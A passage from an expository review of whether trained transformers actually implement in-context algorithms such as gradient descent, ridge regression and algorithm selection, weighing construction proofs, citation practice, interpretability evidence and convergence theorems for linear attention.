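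The same construction works for other losses, but the number of heads then also depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. Each head contributes one function of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$, and the gradient of the squared error needs only two of them. The gradient for logistic regression is a smooth curve that these functions can only approximate, and Bai and colleagues' bound on the number of heads grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

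### Scoring candidates on held-out pairs

To choose between ridge and lasso, a statistician can fit both on part of the data and compare their errors on the rest. Bai and colleagues constructed transformer weights that carry out this procedure, which they called post-ICL validation (ICL stands for in-context learning). Each token carries a flag, which is 1 for the pairs used for fitting, −1 for the held-out pairs and 0 for the query. The candidate methods run in parallel, using separate heads and separate entries of each token. If one method needs fewer layers than another, residual connections carry its result forward until the deeper one finishes. At the end, every token holds the prediction $f_k(x_i)$ of each candidate $k$ for its own input.

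Their Proposition 15 says that three more layers suffice to choose. The work can divide among them like this:

1. In the first layer, attention computes the validation losses. Each head evaluates one piece of the squared error between $f_k(x_j)$ and $y_j$, and the flag switches off all tokens except the held-out ones. The average over tokens puts the loss of each candidate into every token.
2. The feed-forward stages of the first two layers compare the losses and turn them into weights that sum to one. Any candidate whose loss exceeds the smallest by more than a tolerance $\gamma$ gets the weight zero.
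3. In the third layer, the query vector holds $f_k(x_i)$ and the key holds the weight of candidate $k$. Their product is the score, and adding over the candidates gives the combined prediction.

Suppose the prompt also contains the pair $(1,-1)\to 3$ and the flag marks it as held out. Ridge, with weights $(9/8,-3/8)$, predicts 1.5 and has a squared error of 2.25. Lasso, with weights $(1,0)$, predicts 1 and has a squared error of 4. There are five tokens, so after averaging each of them holds 0.45 for ridge and 0.8 for lasso. For two candidates, the weight on ridge can be

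$$\frac12+\frac{0.8-0.45}{2\gamma},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.1$ this comes out as 1, so the network answers the query with ridge's 3/8. With $\gamma=0.7$ the weight is 0.75, and the answer is a blend, 0.53. A blend is what the proposition allows, since it promises only a weighted average of candidates that are within $\gamma$ of the best.

The quality of the choice depends on the held-out pairs. If the held-out pair were $(2,2)\to 2$, lasso would predict it exactly and ridge would have an error of 0.25, so the selector would switch to lasso. Because of this dependence, the bound in the proposition includes a term for the largest gap between a candidate's loss on the held-out pairs and its true expected loss. The procedure can also only select from its candidates. The weights $(2,-1)$ fit all the pairs here exactly, so least squares would have had zero held-out error, but it wasn't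 a candidate.

Bai and colleagues work this out in full for ridge regression with $K$ different penalties. The network needs a number of heads proportional to $K$, and its depth grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as it does for one ridge regression. They then apply the network to prompts whose noise level is one of $K$ values but isn't given in the input. The best possible predictor for such prompts averages $K$ ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. Their network doesn't compute those weights, but its risk is within order $(\log K/n)^{1/3}$ of the lowest possible once $n$ and $d$ are large enough.

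That rate is slow. For four noise levels and 20 examples, the expression is 0.41 before any constant factor, while always answering zero gives an error of only about 0.5 in the same units when the noise is small. The theorem shows that selection is possible on long prompts, but it gives little information about prompts of the length used in the experiments.

### Testing the outputs before choosing

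The other mechanism, pre-ICL testing, computes a summary of the prompt without holding out any examples and uses it to choose the method. Bai and colleagues' main example distinguishes regression, where outputs can be any number, from classification, where they are 0 or 1. The test averages a function $\psi(y_i)$ over the examples, which is 1 when $y_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, falls linearly to zero at a distance $\varepsilon$ from those values, and is zero everywhere else. Its graph is two triangles with six corners in all, and a single attention layer with six heads computes the average exactly.

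For the outputs 2, −1 and 1 and a small $\varepsilon$, the values of $\psi$ are 0, 0 and 1, so their average is 1/3. Only an average near 1 indicates classification, so the network uses least squares. If every output were 0 or 1, it would return the logistic regression prediction. Bai and colleagues prove that when the outputs have a continuous distribution, the network uses least squares with high probability. The probability is below 1 because a few outputs may fall near 0 or 1 by chance.

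Testing requires a summary, chosen in advance, that reliably separates the cases, whereas held-out scoring works for any list of candidates. But testing leaves all the examples for the fit. Neither method reduces computation, because a transformer runs all its heads on every prompt.

### What Bai and colleagues measured in trained networks

To see whether training produces networks that adapt in this way, Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with the ReLU attention used in their proofs on problems in 20 dimensions. They trained five networks, each on one task: regression without noise, regression with noise of standard deviation 0.1, regression with noise of standard deviation 0.5, sparse regression with three nonzero weights, and classification. Four of the five matched the best textbook method for their task. The sparse regression network, which had ten examples per prompt,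 beat least squares and matched lasso at some penalties but not at the best one.

Bai and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of tasks. One network saw both regression and classification prompts, and another saw regression prompts at four noise levels (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1). They tested each network on two tasks, and it came close to the best method on both. Networks trained on only one of those tasks did well on it but worse on the other.

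They repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a standard masked transformer with softmax attention, on two noise levels. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the best ridge penalty is 0.01 at the lower noise level and 0.25 at the higher. The mixed network came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. This rules out the simplest alternative, that the network uses one compromise penalty for all prompts.

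All these measurements are of prediction error. Bai and colleagues did not look for the candidate fits, the validation losses or the selecting weights inside any trained network, and they list the internal workings of such networks among the open problems. They write only that a network that does well on sufficiently different tasks is "likely" to perform "some level" of in-context algorithm selection.

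For the two noise levels, even this may suggest too much, because the network could reach the same low error by fitting several ridge regressions and scoring them, or by estimating the noise from the examples and setting a single penalty accordingly. The GPT-2 network is also an awkward match for the held-out construction, because that construction relies on flags that mark some pairs as held out, and Bai and colleagues trained GPT-2 without position vectors. They extend their ridge, lasso and testing constructions to masked transformers, but make no such claim for held-out scoring.

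Their theorems about training also concern prediction error. They show that, with enough training prompts, the weights with the lowest training loss among all networks of a given size predict nearly as well as the construction. Those weights may differ from the construction's, and the theorems assume that training finds them.

### Looking for selection inside trained networks

Evidence for the mechanism would have to come from inside the network. In the example with the held-out pair, a network that scores its candidates would contain values of roughly 0.45 and 0.8 in its later layers, and swapping them should change its answer from 3/8 to 1.

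*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) comes nearer to this than Bai and colleagues did, though on a task with discrete tokens. Each token depends on the token a certain number of places earlier, and the network has to infer that distance, the lag, from the sequence. The paper constructs a simplified three-layer transformer with one head per candidate lag in its second layer. The transformer scores every lag by how probable it makes the transitions seen so far, then copies the token at the highest-scoring lag. Much like the held-out comparison, this selects by scoring candidates on the prompt. The construction's attention maps, which show how much weight each token gives to the others, resemble those of trained standard transformers, and the paper takes this as a sign that the trained networks use a closely related algorithm. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the scores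 decide the trained networks' output.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) uses "algorithm selection" in another sense, to mean which of two solutions training settles on. One solution copies from a fixed position, and the other, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The variety of the training data determines which one dominates. After training, the same solution applies to every prompt, so the result has no bearing on whether a network switches methods between prompts.

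Two 2026 papers on regression examine the inside of trained networks, each for one algorithm, without comparing several candidates. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* trains a network to output the least-squares prediction and penalises the absolute size of its output weights, so that those it doesn't need go to zero. The paper does this to check whether the remaining weights are the ones in its construction. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* studies curve fitting with a method that, like gradient descent, improves its answer by repeated small corrections. After training a network on prompts of up to 40 examples, it freezes the weights and trains a separate linear probe on each layer.

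## Why constructions are cited as explanations

The two 2026 regression papers give constructions and also check trained networks. Papers that only cite a construction often skip that check. Literature reviews that move from the claim that transformers can implement an algorithm to the claim that trained ones do usually make the change in one sentence.

### How the wording changes

Akyürek and colleagues limited their theorems to what a transformer can "implement (though not necessarily learn)". Von Oswald and colleagues also wrote that it was not clear whether training finds weights that match their construction. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, cites both papers as showing that "specific weight patterns make transformers perform implicit gradient descent, explaining in-context learning". The first part of that claim is accurate, but "explaining in-context learning"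 implies that the models people see learning in context have weights of this kind, which a construction cannot establish.

Coppola takes the same step with his result on belief propagation, a method that computes probabilities by passing messages between linked statements. He writes that a proof of Turing completeness shows what a transformer "can" compute, whereas his shows what it "does" compute "with these specific weights". But a result that holds for specific weights still shows what a transformer can compute. His paper is a single-author preprint and an extreme case, but milder versions of this step appear in more careful work.

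Ahn and colleagues noted in 2023 that transformers need particular weights to run an algorithm, and that it was unclear whether training could find them. They cited three papers as empirical evidence that transformers do learn to implement gradient descent. One of these, by Garg and colleagues, compared its network on linear functions with least squares, nearest neighbours and an estimate of $w$ that averages the vectors $y_i x_i$. The network's predictions were close to those of least squares rather than those of the averaging estimate, which is one gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$.

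Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, write that for supervised problems "trained transformers can be shown to implement variants of gradient descent". They cite eight papers for this, and mention explicit constructions together with guarantees about training "in special cases". Only some of that evidence is about trained transformers. They describe their own theorem precisely, noting that it guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't give a way to obtain them. They therefore add a training procedure and analyse it separately.

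In the introduction to *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) states that earlier studies found the solver to be "basically the gradient descent algorithm" and calls this natural. In the conclusion, however, Hagiwara describes the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent as "still unclear".

Other citations overcorrect by leaving out the training experiments. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) describes a group of papers that includes those of von Oswald, Akyürek and Bai as "solely concerned with the representational capabilities of transformers", but all three groups also trained networks. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland credit Akyürek and colleagues with a proof that "LLMs can learn a small linear model". This wording keeps "can" but uses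 "learn", which Akyürek and colleagues had ruled out. Their theorem is about an architecture with chosen weights, not a language model.

### Verbs, titles and matching curves

Constructions are cited as explanations partly because the wording is ambiguous. "Implement" can mean that suitable weights exist or that trained models actually work that way, and "transformers" can mean some, most or all of them. Liang and Lai write in their abstract that a linear attention block "can provably implement" certain methods, but their title drops the "can", which makes a stronger claim seem proved. Ambiguity doesn't account for Coppola's "explaining", which has only one meaning.

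Titles also lead readers to cite constructions as explanations. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process", and they stated the general claim as Hypothesis 1, "Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent". That is also the paper's title, so anyone who cites the title as a finding is citing a hypothesis. A 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues on language models has appeared under two titles. Hagiwara lists it with "secretly perform gradient descent", while the reference list of *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) has "implicitly perform". Neither wording is hedged, although a title can include a hedge, as in the subtitle of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), "Transformers may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent". But titles can't be the whole cause, since Hagiwara cites these papers by title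 and remains doubtful.

Matching curves probably do more harm, because they look like the missing test of whether training finds the construction. Coppola trained a standard transformer to output exact probabilities, and its average error on new problems was about 0.00075. He correctly concedes that the network has found some way to get the right answers and that its internal values need not correspond to the quantities in his proof. But he contradicts this by ending the section with the claim that "the experiment confirms the mechanism is what gradient descent finds".

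Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. An undated announcement of a talk on the work of Akyürek and colleagues lists as an empirical fact that trained transformers come very close to the best possible predictor and "do not learn in-context by gradient descent". *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs fewer steps. The negative conclusion is safer, because predictions are better at ruling out an algorithm than at confirming it.

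### The argument from simplicity

A better reason to expect training to find a construction is that there are few other solutions when the weights are few and the operation suits the architecture. This argument can be made exact for one layer of linear attention.

Suppose each example token holds $(x_i,y_i)$, the query token holds $(x_\star,0)$, and the query receives nothing from itself. Whatever the weights, the layer's prediction has the form

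$$\sum_i\big(x_i^\top A\,x_\star+y_i\,(a\cdot x_\star)\big)\big(b\cdot x_i+c\,y_i\big)$$

for some matrix $A$, vectors $a$ and $b$, and number $c$. In the training prompts, $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. Reversing the sign of $w$ reverses every $y_i$ and also the correct answer. The terms with no $y_i$ or with two of them stay the same, so on average they have no relation to the answer and can only add error. The remaining terms are

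$$\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top M x_\star,\qquad M=cA+b\,a^\top,$$

and this is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. A layer of this kind that reaches the lowest possible error must therefore be taking such a step, because the architecture offers nothing better.

The argument fails for more expressive networks. A second layer multiplies the results of the first, and softmax and feed-forward units add functions that this formula doesn't cover. Such a network can implement many algorithms, and the fact that one of them is short to describe doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

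Hagiwara's experiment tests whether trained networks use a construction that rivals gradient descent. The construction computes the exact least-squares line for one-dimensional inputs, using layer normalisation to divide by the input variance. It needs only two layers, two heads and four entries per token. Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size on prompts of 50 examples, with the least-squares prediction as the target and a penalty meant to encourage compact solutions. If a network divides as the construction does, the reciprocal of the spread in its second normalisation should rise and fall with the reciprocal of the input variance.

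The correlation between the two was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. The most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51. Another run had a correlation of only 0.10 but almost the same error as the better of the two matching runs (0.00074 against 0.00072). So a small construction that exactly fitted the network clearly appeared in only a minority of runs, even though the target was the function that the construction computes. Hagiwara adds that the network may be too shallow for enough gradient steps, so the failures aren't evidence for gradient descent either.

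### The appeal of known answers

Regression is also cited because researchers know the right answers. On the noiseless task of Garg and colleagues, for example, they can compute how far a network falls short of least squares. They can also work out each candidate algorithm's intermediate values beforehand and look for them in the network, and new prompts are easy to generate. For "What is the capital of Germany?", by contrast, nobody has specified which model gradient descent would fit or what loss it would minimize. A claim about mechanism is most valuable when a test could show it to be false, so one clean result on regression may deserve more trust than many loose observations of language models.

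Regression is easy to check, which is a strong reason to do the experiments on it but a much weaker reason to cite them as an account of in-context learning in general, because language lacks the features that make checking easy.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

The philosopher of science Carl Craver gives terms for this difference in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). How-possibly models describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, and how-actually models describe the ones that do. How-plausibly models fall between the two and are consistent with what is known about the system.

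One of his main examples is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations reproduced the changes in a nerve membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium very well. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that equations of a quite different form might have fitted the data equally well, and they didn't know what in the membrane caused the changes. Later researchers identified the ion channels, proteins that open and close to control the flow of ions.

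By this standard, constructions are how-possibly models, and some are implausible for a given network. For example, the gradient construction of Akyürek and colleagues needs far more layers than the networks they trained had.

How-possibly models still have uses. They can refute a claim that something is impossible, as the first constructions did, and they can help researchers decide what to look for. Researchers could compare the matrices of von Oswald and colleagues with trained weights, for example. Coppola lists patterns that attention matrices should have if a network runs belief propagation, and he rightly presents them as predictions that could fail. Every weight and activation in a transformer can be inspected, so researchers can test a how-possibly model of a small network directly, without waiting decades for a new kind of microscope as they might with nerve cells.

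### How much a construction should raise confidence

Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone has a construction, that a particular trained network runs gradient descent. If it does, suitable weights certainly exist. If it runs something else, suitable weights may exist anyway, with probability $e$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of gradient descent after someone proves that they exist:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e}.$$

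For $p=25\%$, the probability rises to 40% if $e=50\%$, but only to 27% if $e=90\%$. A construction is therefore strong evidence only for someone who thought it unlikely that the architecture could run the algorithm.

Rival constructions then take back most of the gain. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities: gradient descent, the exact ridge formula, a second-order method, and something nobody has described. Each of the three named algorithms has a 50% chance of being possible if the network doesn't use it, independently of the others. The probabilities develop like this:

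| Constructions known for | Gradient descent | Exact ridge | Second-order | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gradient descent | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Gradient descent and exact ridge | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| All three | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |

The three named algorithms again end up equally probable, each gaining a little probability from the fourth possibility. With $e=90\%$, gradient descent ends up with a probability of 26%. The real literature resembles the last row. There are constructions for gradient descent and exact ridge regression, and Nichani and colleagues mention others for higher-order methods such as Newton's. Each construction is also a reason to raise $e$, since it suggests that transformers can run a great many algorithms.

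The starting values are only illustrative, and they should take simplicity into account. Someone who thinks that training favours small solutions can give gradient descent a higher $p$ because it needs just one head per step. The proof provides no evidence for that view of training.

A proof that no network of the trained size could run gradient descent would reduce the probability to zero. A test on the trained network can also move the figures much further than a construction can. For example, an observation with a 90% chance of turning up if the network uses gradient descent, and a 10% chance otherwise, would raise the 29% in the last row to 78%.

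### The forum critique and learned optimisers

In their abstract, von Oswald and colleagues write that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", which brought the claim into AI safety discussions. Hubinger and colleagues had coined the term in 2019 for a learned model that is itself an optimiser. Safety researchers worry that such a model's objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on. If GPT had learned gradient descent while training to predict the next word, they would have a working example to study.

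*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, is by a reader who had hoped for an explanation of how GPT learns from examples. After skimming the abstract, the author concluded that the paper provided one. On a closer reading, the author found that the paper was mostly about small networks trained specifically to solve regression problems.

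Blaine also objected that much of the evidence within regression was only a match in loss and predictions. The post gives more weight to a comparison of sensitivities, or how each model's prediction changes with the query input. For a single linear attention layer, the sensitivities perfectly matched those of one gradient step, and Blaine accepted the result.

With more layers, the trained transformers no longer matched gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues restored the match with a variant called GD++, which also lets the layers shrink the inputs, using a tuned parameter $\gamma$. Blaine suspected that this left too much freedom to find a fit. Single softmax layers didn't match gradient descent perfectly either.

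The suspicion about GD++ is partly fair, because a variant introduced after a mismatch needs a test it wasn't chosen to pass. However, GD++ adds only one tuned number, and a commenter replied that its dynamics are almost identical to those expected from gradient descent on linear regression. Blaine also asked why GD++ appears in two-layer but not one-layer networks. The construction explains this, because only a later layer can use the shrunken inputs.

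For linear models, the sensitivity measure shows only that two functions agree up to scale, so it is open to the same objection as matching predictions. The post doesn't mention this limitation. It hardly matters in one layer of linear attention, because the architecture leaves so little choice of algorithm, but it does matter in deeper networks.

Even the accepted result is a modest example of a learned optimiser. One gradient step from zero gives a weighted sum of the outputs, which the layer computes without trying out candidate solutions. The step's objective is squared error on the examples, which is close to the training objective of squared error on the query. The worrying case is an internal objective that differs from the training objective, and a regression network of this kind is of little use for studying that.

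Blaine found Dai and colleagues' paper on language models even less convincing. The paper rewrites a linear attention layer as a "meta-gradient" update without naming the function whose gradient it is. Coppola also has a theorem that any transformer with sigmoid feed-forward units performs a form of belief propagation, whatever its weights. It has a similar weakness, because it holds for random weights too and so can't be used to tell what a network learned in training.

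One commenter proposed predictive coding as an alternative. A reply worked out a version in which each layer compares its predictions with the actual next tokens in the prompt and uses the errors to correct all its predictions at once. The reply called gradient descent "equally compelling, and equally unproven".

Another commenter pointed to the logit lens and the tuned lens, probes that turn a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next word. These guesses improve from layer to layer, which could mean that the model refines its answer step by step. The response was that later layers hold more useful features in any network. In an image classifier, for instance, early layers detect lines and later ones detect faces. A single probe that works at every layer would be a better sign of step-by-step refinement. In the published tuned-lens results, probes lost a little accuracy when moved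 to another layer, and usually lost more the further they moved. The commenter suggested that the loss might be so small because residual connections carry most information forward unchanged. In that case, a probe could work across layers without any optimisation inside the model.

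## Checking whether training is proved to reach the construction

Showing that training finds suitable weights, and not only that they exist, requires a theorem about training itself. Several groups have proved such theorems since 2023, almost always for linear attention and Gaussian inputs. Their results vary a great deal, although the abstracts can sound alike.

### Three kinds of theorem in a two-weight example

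In one-dimensional in-context regression with very long prompts, a single linear attention layer with only two nonzero weights, $p$ and $q$, gives example $i$ the score $q\,x_i x_\star$ and the value $p\,y_i$. If the inputs have variance 1, the layer predicts $pq\cdot w x_\star$, and its average squared error over prompts is $(1-pq)^2$.

The error is zero when $pq=1$, which is a full gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$. But the gradient of the error also vanishes at $p=q=0$, where the layer outputs zero whatever the examples are. Training from $p=q=0.1$ raises both weights to 1, while training from $p=0.1$ and $q=-0.1$ moves both to zero and stops there.

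A theorem about training can therefore make three different claims:

- A *global-minimum theorem* states that the weights with the lowest possible loss carry out the algorithm. Here, these are the weights with $pq=1$.
- A *stationary-point theorem* states that some of the points where the gradient vanishes carry out the algorithm. Training could stop at one of them, but it could also stop at a point like $p=q=0$.
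- A *convergence theorem* states that a particular training procedure, from a particular starting point, ends at weights that carry out the algorithm.

Only a convergence theorem proves the training claim. In the example, training fails only if it starts with $p$ exactly equal to $-q$, because the slightest imbalance between them eventually lets it escape from zero. In larger networks it is much harder to tell which starting points are harmless, so convergence proofs usually restrict the initialisation. They also tend to idealise training by replacing gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps, and by using the population loss, the average over all possible prompts, as if training data were unlimited.

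### Why the best single layer uses a preconditioner

By the sign argument in the previous section, the best single layer of linear attention must predict $\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top M x_\star$, which is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero, but that argument does not determine the matrix $M$. Ahn and colleagues derived $M$ for noiseless outputs, Gaussian inputs with any covariance $\Sigma$, and hidden weights $w$ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

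Write $M=A/n$ and $S=\frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, the covariance measured on the $n$ examples in the prompt. Since $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, the layer in effect estimates $w$ by $A^\top S w$. Rotating the axes makes the input entries uncorrelated, with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, and leaves the distribution of $w$ unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input entry together with the matching entry of $w$ also changes nothing, so off-diagonal entries of $A$ can only add error. With diagonal entries $a_j$, the layer's estimate of $w_j$ is

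$$a_j\Big(S_{jj}\,w_j+\sum_{k\neq j}S_{jk}\,w_k\Big).$$

The first term is the signal. $S_{jj}$ averages $\lambda_j$, so an $a_j$ close to $1/\lambda_j$ would recover $w_j$. The other terms come from chance correlations between input entries. They average zero, but in a prompt of $n$ examples their mean square is $\lambda_j\lambda_k/n$, and they leak the other weights into the estimate. The average squared error of the estimate is

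$$1-2a_j\lambda_j+a_j^2\lambda_j\Big(\lambda_j+\frac{\lambda_j+\sum_k\lambda_k}{n}\Big),$$

a parabola in $a_j$ with its lowest point at

$$a_j=\frac{1}{\lambda_j+\frac1n\big(\lambda_j+\sum_k\lambda_k\big)}.$$

These are the entries of the preconditioner in Ahn and colleagues' Theorem 1. The $\lambda_j$ in the denominator makes steps longer in directions where the inputs vary little, and the rest of the denominator shortens all steps when the prompt has too few examples to be reliable.

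For example, suppose the input has two entries, with variances 1 and 1/4. With ten examples, the best factors are 0.82 and 2.5. With a thousand examples, they are 0.998 and 3.98, close to the inverse variances 1 and 4. Plain gradient descent has to use one step size for both entries. With ten examples, the best single step size is 0.85, which leaves 28% of the error of always answering zero, while the preconditioned step leaves 22%. If all variances are 1, the formula gives $n/(n+d+1)$, the best step size for a layer tuned to one prompt length.

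The loss is non-convex because it depends on the product of two trainable matrices. In the formal proof, Ahn and colleagues replace this product with a single free matrix for each input entry. The loss is convex in that matrix, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. They then check that one attention head can realise all the solutions at once.

The training distribution determines the preconditioner, so the matrix is the same for every prompt, even a prompt whose inputs have unusual variances. Least squares instead uses the prompt's own $S$.

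Ahn and colleagues prove a similar theorem for one layer that keeps only the positive part of each score, with inputs of equal variance and one restriction on the weights. The optimal matrices again have the form of von Oswald and colleagues' construction, with a larger step size. But this layer gives zero weight to examples with negative scores, so it doesn't take a gradient step on the whole prompt. With ten examples in ten dimensions, its error is 70% of the error from always answering zero, compared with 52% for linear attention. So the same pattern of weights can carry out a different algorithm when the attention function changes.

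All of this concerns the global minimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained transformers learn linear models in-context* that gradient flow on the population loss, starting from a particular symmetric random initialisation, takes a single linear layer to the optimum that Ahn and colleagues describe. The training claim is therefore proved for this one architecture and task, and the mechanism claim nearly follows from it by the sign argument.

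### Solving for the weights, and testing whether the data determine them

*Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) uses the same trick of merging the matrices, for one layer with any number of heads and for any data distribution. The layer's output is a fixed set of cubic expressions in the prompt, multiplied by coefficients that depend only on the weights. These coefficients form one large matrix. Fitting this matrix without constraints is ordinary least squares, and a standard decomposition then splits the result into attention heads. For tokens with $d$ entries, the method needs a number of training prompts proportional to $d^4/\varepsilon$, plus a term for the failure probability, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible layer. The resulting layer may have up to $d^2$ heads. For a 20-dimensional regression task with 21 entries per token, that is up to 441 heads,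 compared with one in the construction.

So finding the best layer is computationally easy. But the theorem is about a least-squares solver, which isn't used to train transformers, and gives no guarantee for gradient training. In the paper's experiments with stochastic gradient descent on data generated by a random one-layer network, extra heads brought the trained networks close to the solver's result, but extra layers didn't consistently help.

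The same paper gives a test for whether a dataset determines what the layer computes. The test evaluates the cubic expressions on every prompt and averages their products in a matrix. If the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is above zero, no weighted combination of the expressions vanishes on all the training prompts. Any two networks that reach the lowest training error then give the same output on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. This guarantee holds if some network with the given number of heads fits the data exactly, or if the network has at least $d^2$ heads. The paper also bounds how much the outputs of networks with nearly the lowest error can differ, and the bound loosens as the eigenvalue approaches zero.

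The paper doesn't apply the test to in-context regression, but its reasoning carries over to the layer that Ahn and colleagues study. The expressions that involve the query's own output entry must be left out, because that entry is blank in every prompt. Suppose that every training prompt used the same hidden vector $w$. One network could read the outputs $y_i$ from the prompt, while another could store $w$ in its value matrix and compute $w\cdot x_i$. The two would agree on all the training prompts but disagree on prompts with a different $w$. The test detects this, because the sum of $x_i y_i$ is then a fixed combination of other expressions, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

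Two hidden vectors $w$ and $w'$ aren't enough to determine the function either, because the expressions can represent the product $(y_i-w\cdot x_i)(y_i-w'\cdot x_i)$, which is zero for every example. With three different vectors and Gaussian inputs, no such identity exists, and the data determine the function.

Passing this test determines the function the model computes but not its weights. The test also applies only to a single layer of linear attention, and in a deeper network even knowing the function would not determine the mechanism.

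### Several layers

With more than one layer, the loss depends on products of many weight matrices, and the results are weaker or require more restrictions. Ahn and colleagues fix most entries of each layer and leave one $d\times d$ block $A_l$ free, so the network can only run preconditioned gradient descent, and training determines only the preconditioners. They draw inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and hidden weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is equivalent to linearly transforming the inputs of a problem where both covariances are the identity.

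Ahn and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the set of weights in which every $A_l$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ contains points where the gradient is as close to zero as one likes. The proof follows a path inside the set along which the loss falls as fast as under gradient flow. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the gradient along the path must eventually become tiny. They point out that the set may contain no point where the gradient is exactly zero. They also prove that the loss can have several stationary points, and they don't claim that all of them correspond to gradient methods. In their experiments with three layers, the weights ended near multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

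They obtain a global minimum only for two layers, with inputs of equal variance and symmetric blocks. Some optimal network then has diagonal $A_1$ and $A_2$, which gives each input entry its own step size. Another theorem, about stationary points, covers layers that change the inputs as well as the outputs. When the inputs have equal variance, the resulting algorithm is von Oswald and colleagues' GD++. This weakens the suspicion that GD++ was just a convenient fit, because it follows from analyzing the loss, without anyone tuning it to match a trained network.

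Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, simplified the problem by using the same layer $L$ times. Such a looped transformer has one block $A$ to train, plus a vector $u$ that can mix the inputs into the predictions. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by $I-SA$. With $u=0$, the loss after $L$ passes is

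$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(I-A^{1/2}SA^{1/2})^{2L}\big].$$

If the measured covariance $S$ always equalled $\Sigma$, setting $A=\Sigma^{-1}$ would remove the error in one pass. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that for long enough prompts, the global minimum has $u=0$ and $A$ close to $\Sigma^{-1}$. The optimal looped network therefore runs exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

They also prove convergence when $\Sigma=I$ and $u$ is fixed at zero. The central step is to prove gradient dominance, meaning that wherever the loss $\ell$ is above a certain floor, the squared size of the gradient is at least $\ell^{(2L-1)/L}/16$. Training therefore can't stall above the floor, although it slows as the loss shrinks.

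One of their simplifications removes the difficulty in the two-weight example by fixing the weight that plays the role of $p$ at 1. Training then adjusts only $q$, which rules out the useless point $p=q=0$. This is a reasonable way to make the problem tractable, but ordinary training changes both weights.

### A guarantee weaker than one gradient step

The prompts in these theorems have to be very long. For two loops in ten dimensions, Gatmiry and colleagues' global-minimum result requires about 655 million examples per prompt. Their convergence theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, and that bound is at least $16L\cdot16^L\,d/\sqrt n$. With two loops, this expression is below $d$, the loss of always answering zero, only if the prompt has more than 67 million examples.

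Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, objected that a single layer taking one gradient step has a loss of order $d^2/n$, below the floor in the looped theorem. They cite the floor in a somewhat different form from the one above, but the objection holds for both, at least when $n$ is $d^2$ or more. With 67 million examples in ten dimensions, one well-chosen gradient step leaves a loss of about 0.0000016, while the theorem guarantees only a loss of about 10. The theorem therefore does not prove that training finds a multi-step algorithm better than a single step.

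The objection is to the bound, and trained looped networks do much better than the bound guarantees. In Gatmiry and colleagues' five-dimensional experiments, $A$ came close to the identity matrix even with fewer examples than dimensions.

Huang and colleagues improved the bound with a sharper estimate of how far $S$ is from the identity. Their bound requires a prompt length of at least $d$ times logarithmic factors, about $\log d$ loops and a starting matrix $A$ of bounded size. The guaranteed loss is then of order $(L^2 d\log^2 d/n)^L$. This falls with $n$ as $n^{-L}$, while the loss of a single step falls only as $1/n$, so extra loops provably help. This proves that gradient flow finds a useful multi-step algorithm in a network whose layers all share their weights and have no softmax.

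### Training on written-out gradient steps

Huang and colleagues' main theorem is about chain of thought, in which a network writes intermediate results as extra tokens and reads them back. Their network has one linear attention layer. The prompt contains the examples and a starting vector $w_0=0$, and at each step the network appends a new estimate of the whole weight vector.

The optimal weights for this set-up resemble Bai and colleagues' ridge construction, so each pass adds one gradient step to the latest estimate. Without the extra tokens, the layer can do no better than a single gradient step of size $n/(n+d+1)$. If $n$ is only slightly larger than $d$, this leaves an error that grows with the dimension. Huang and colleagues prove that about $\log d$ written-out steps are enough to recover $w$ almost exactly.

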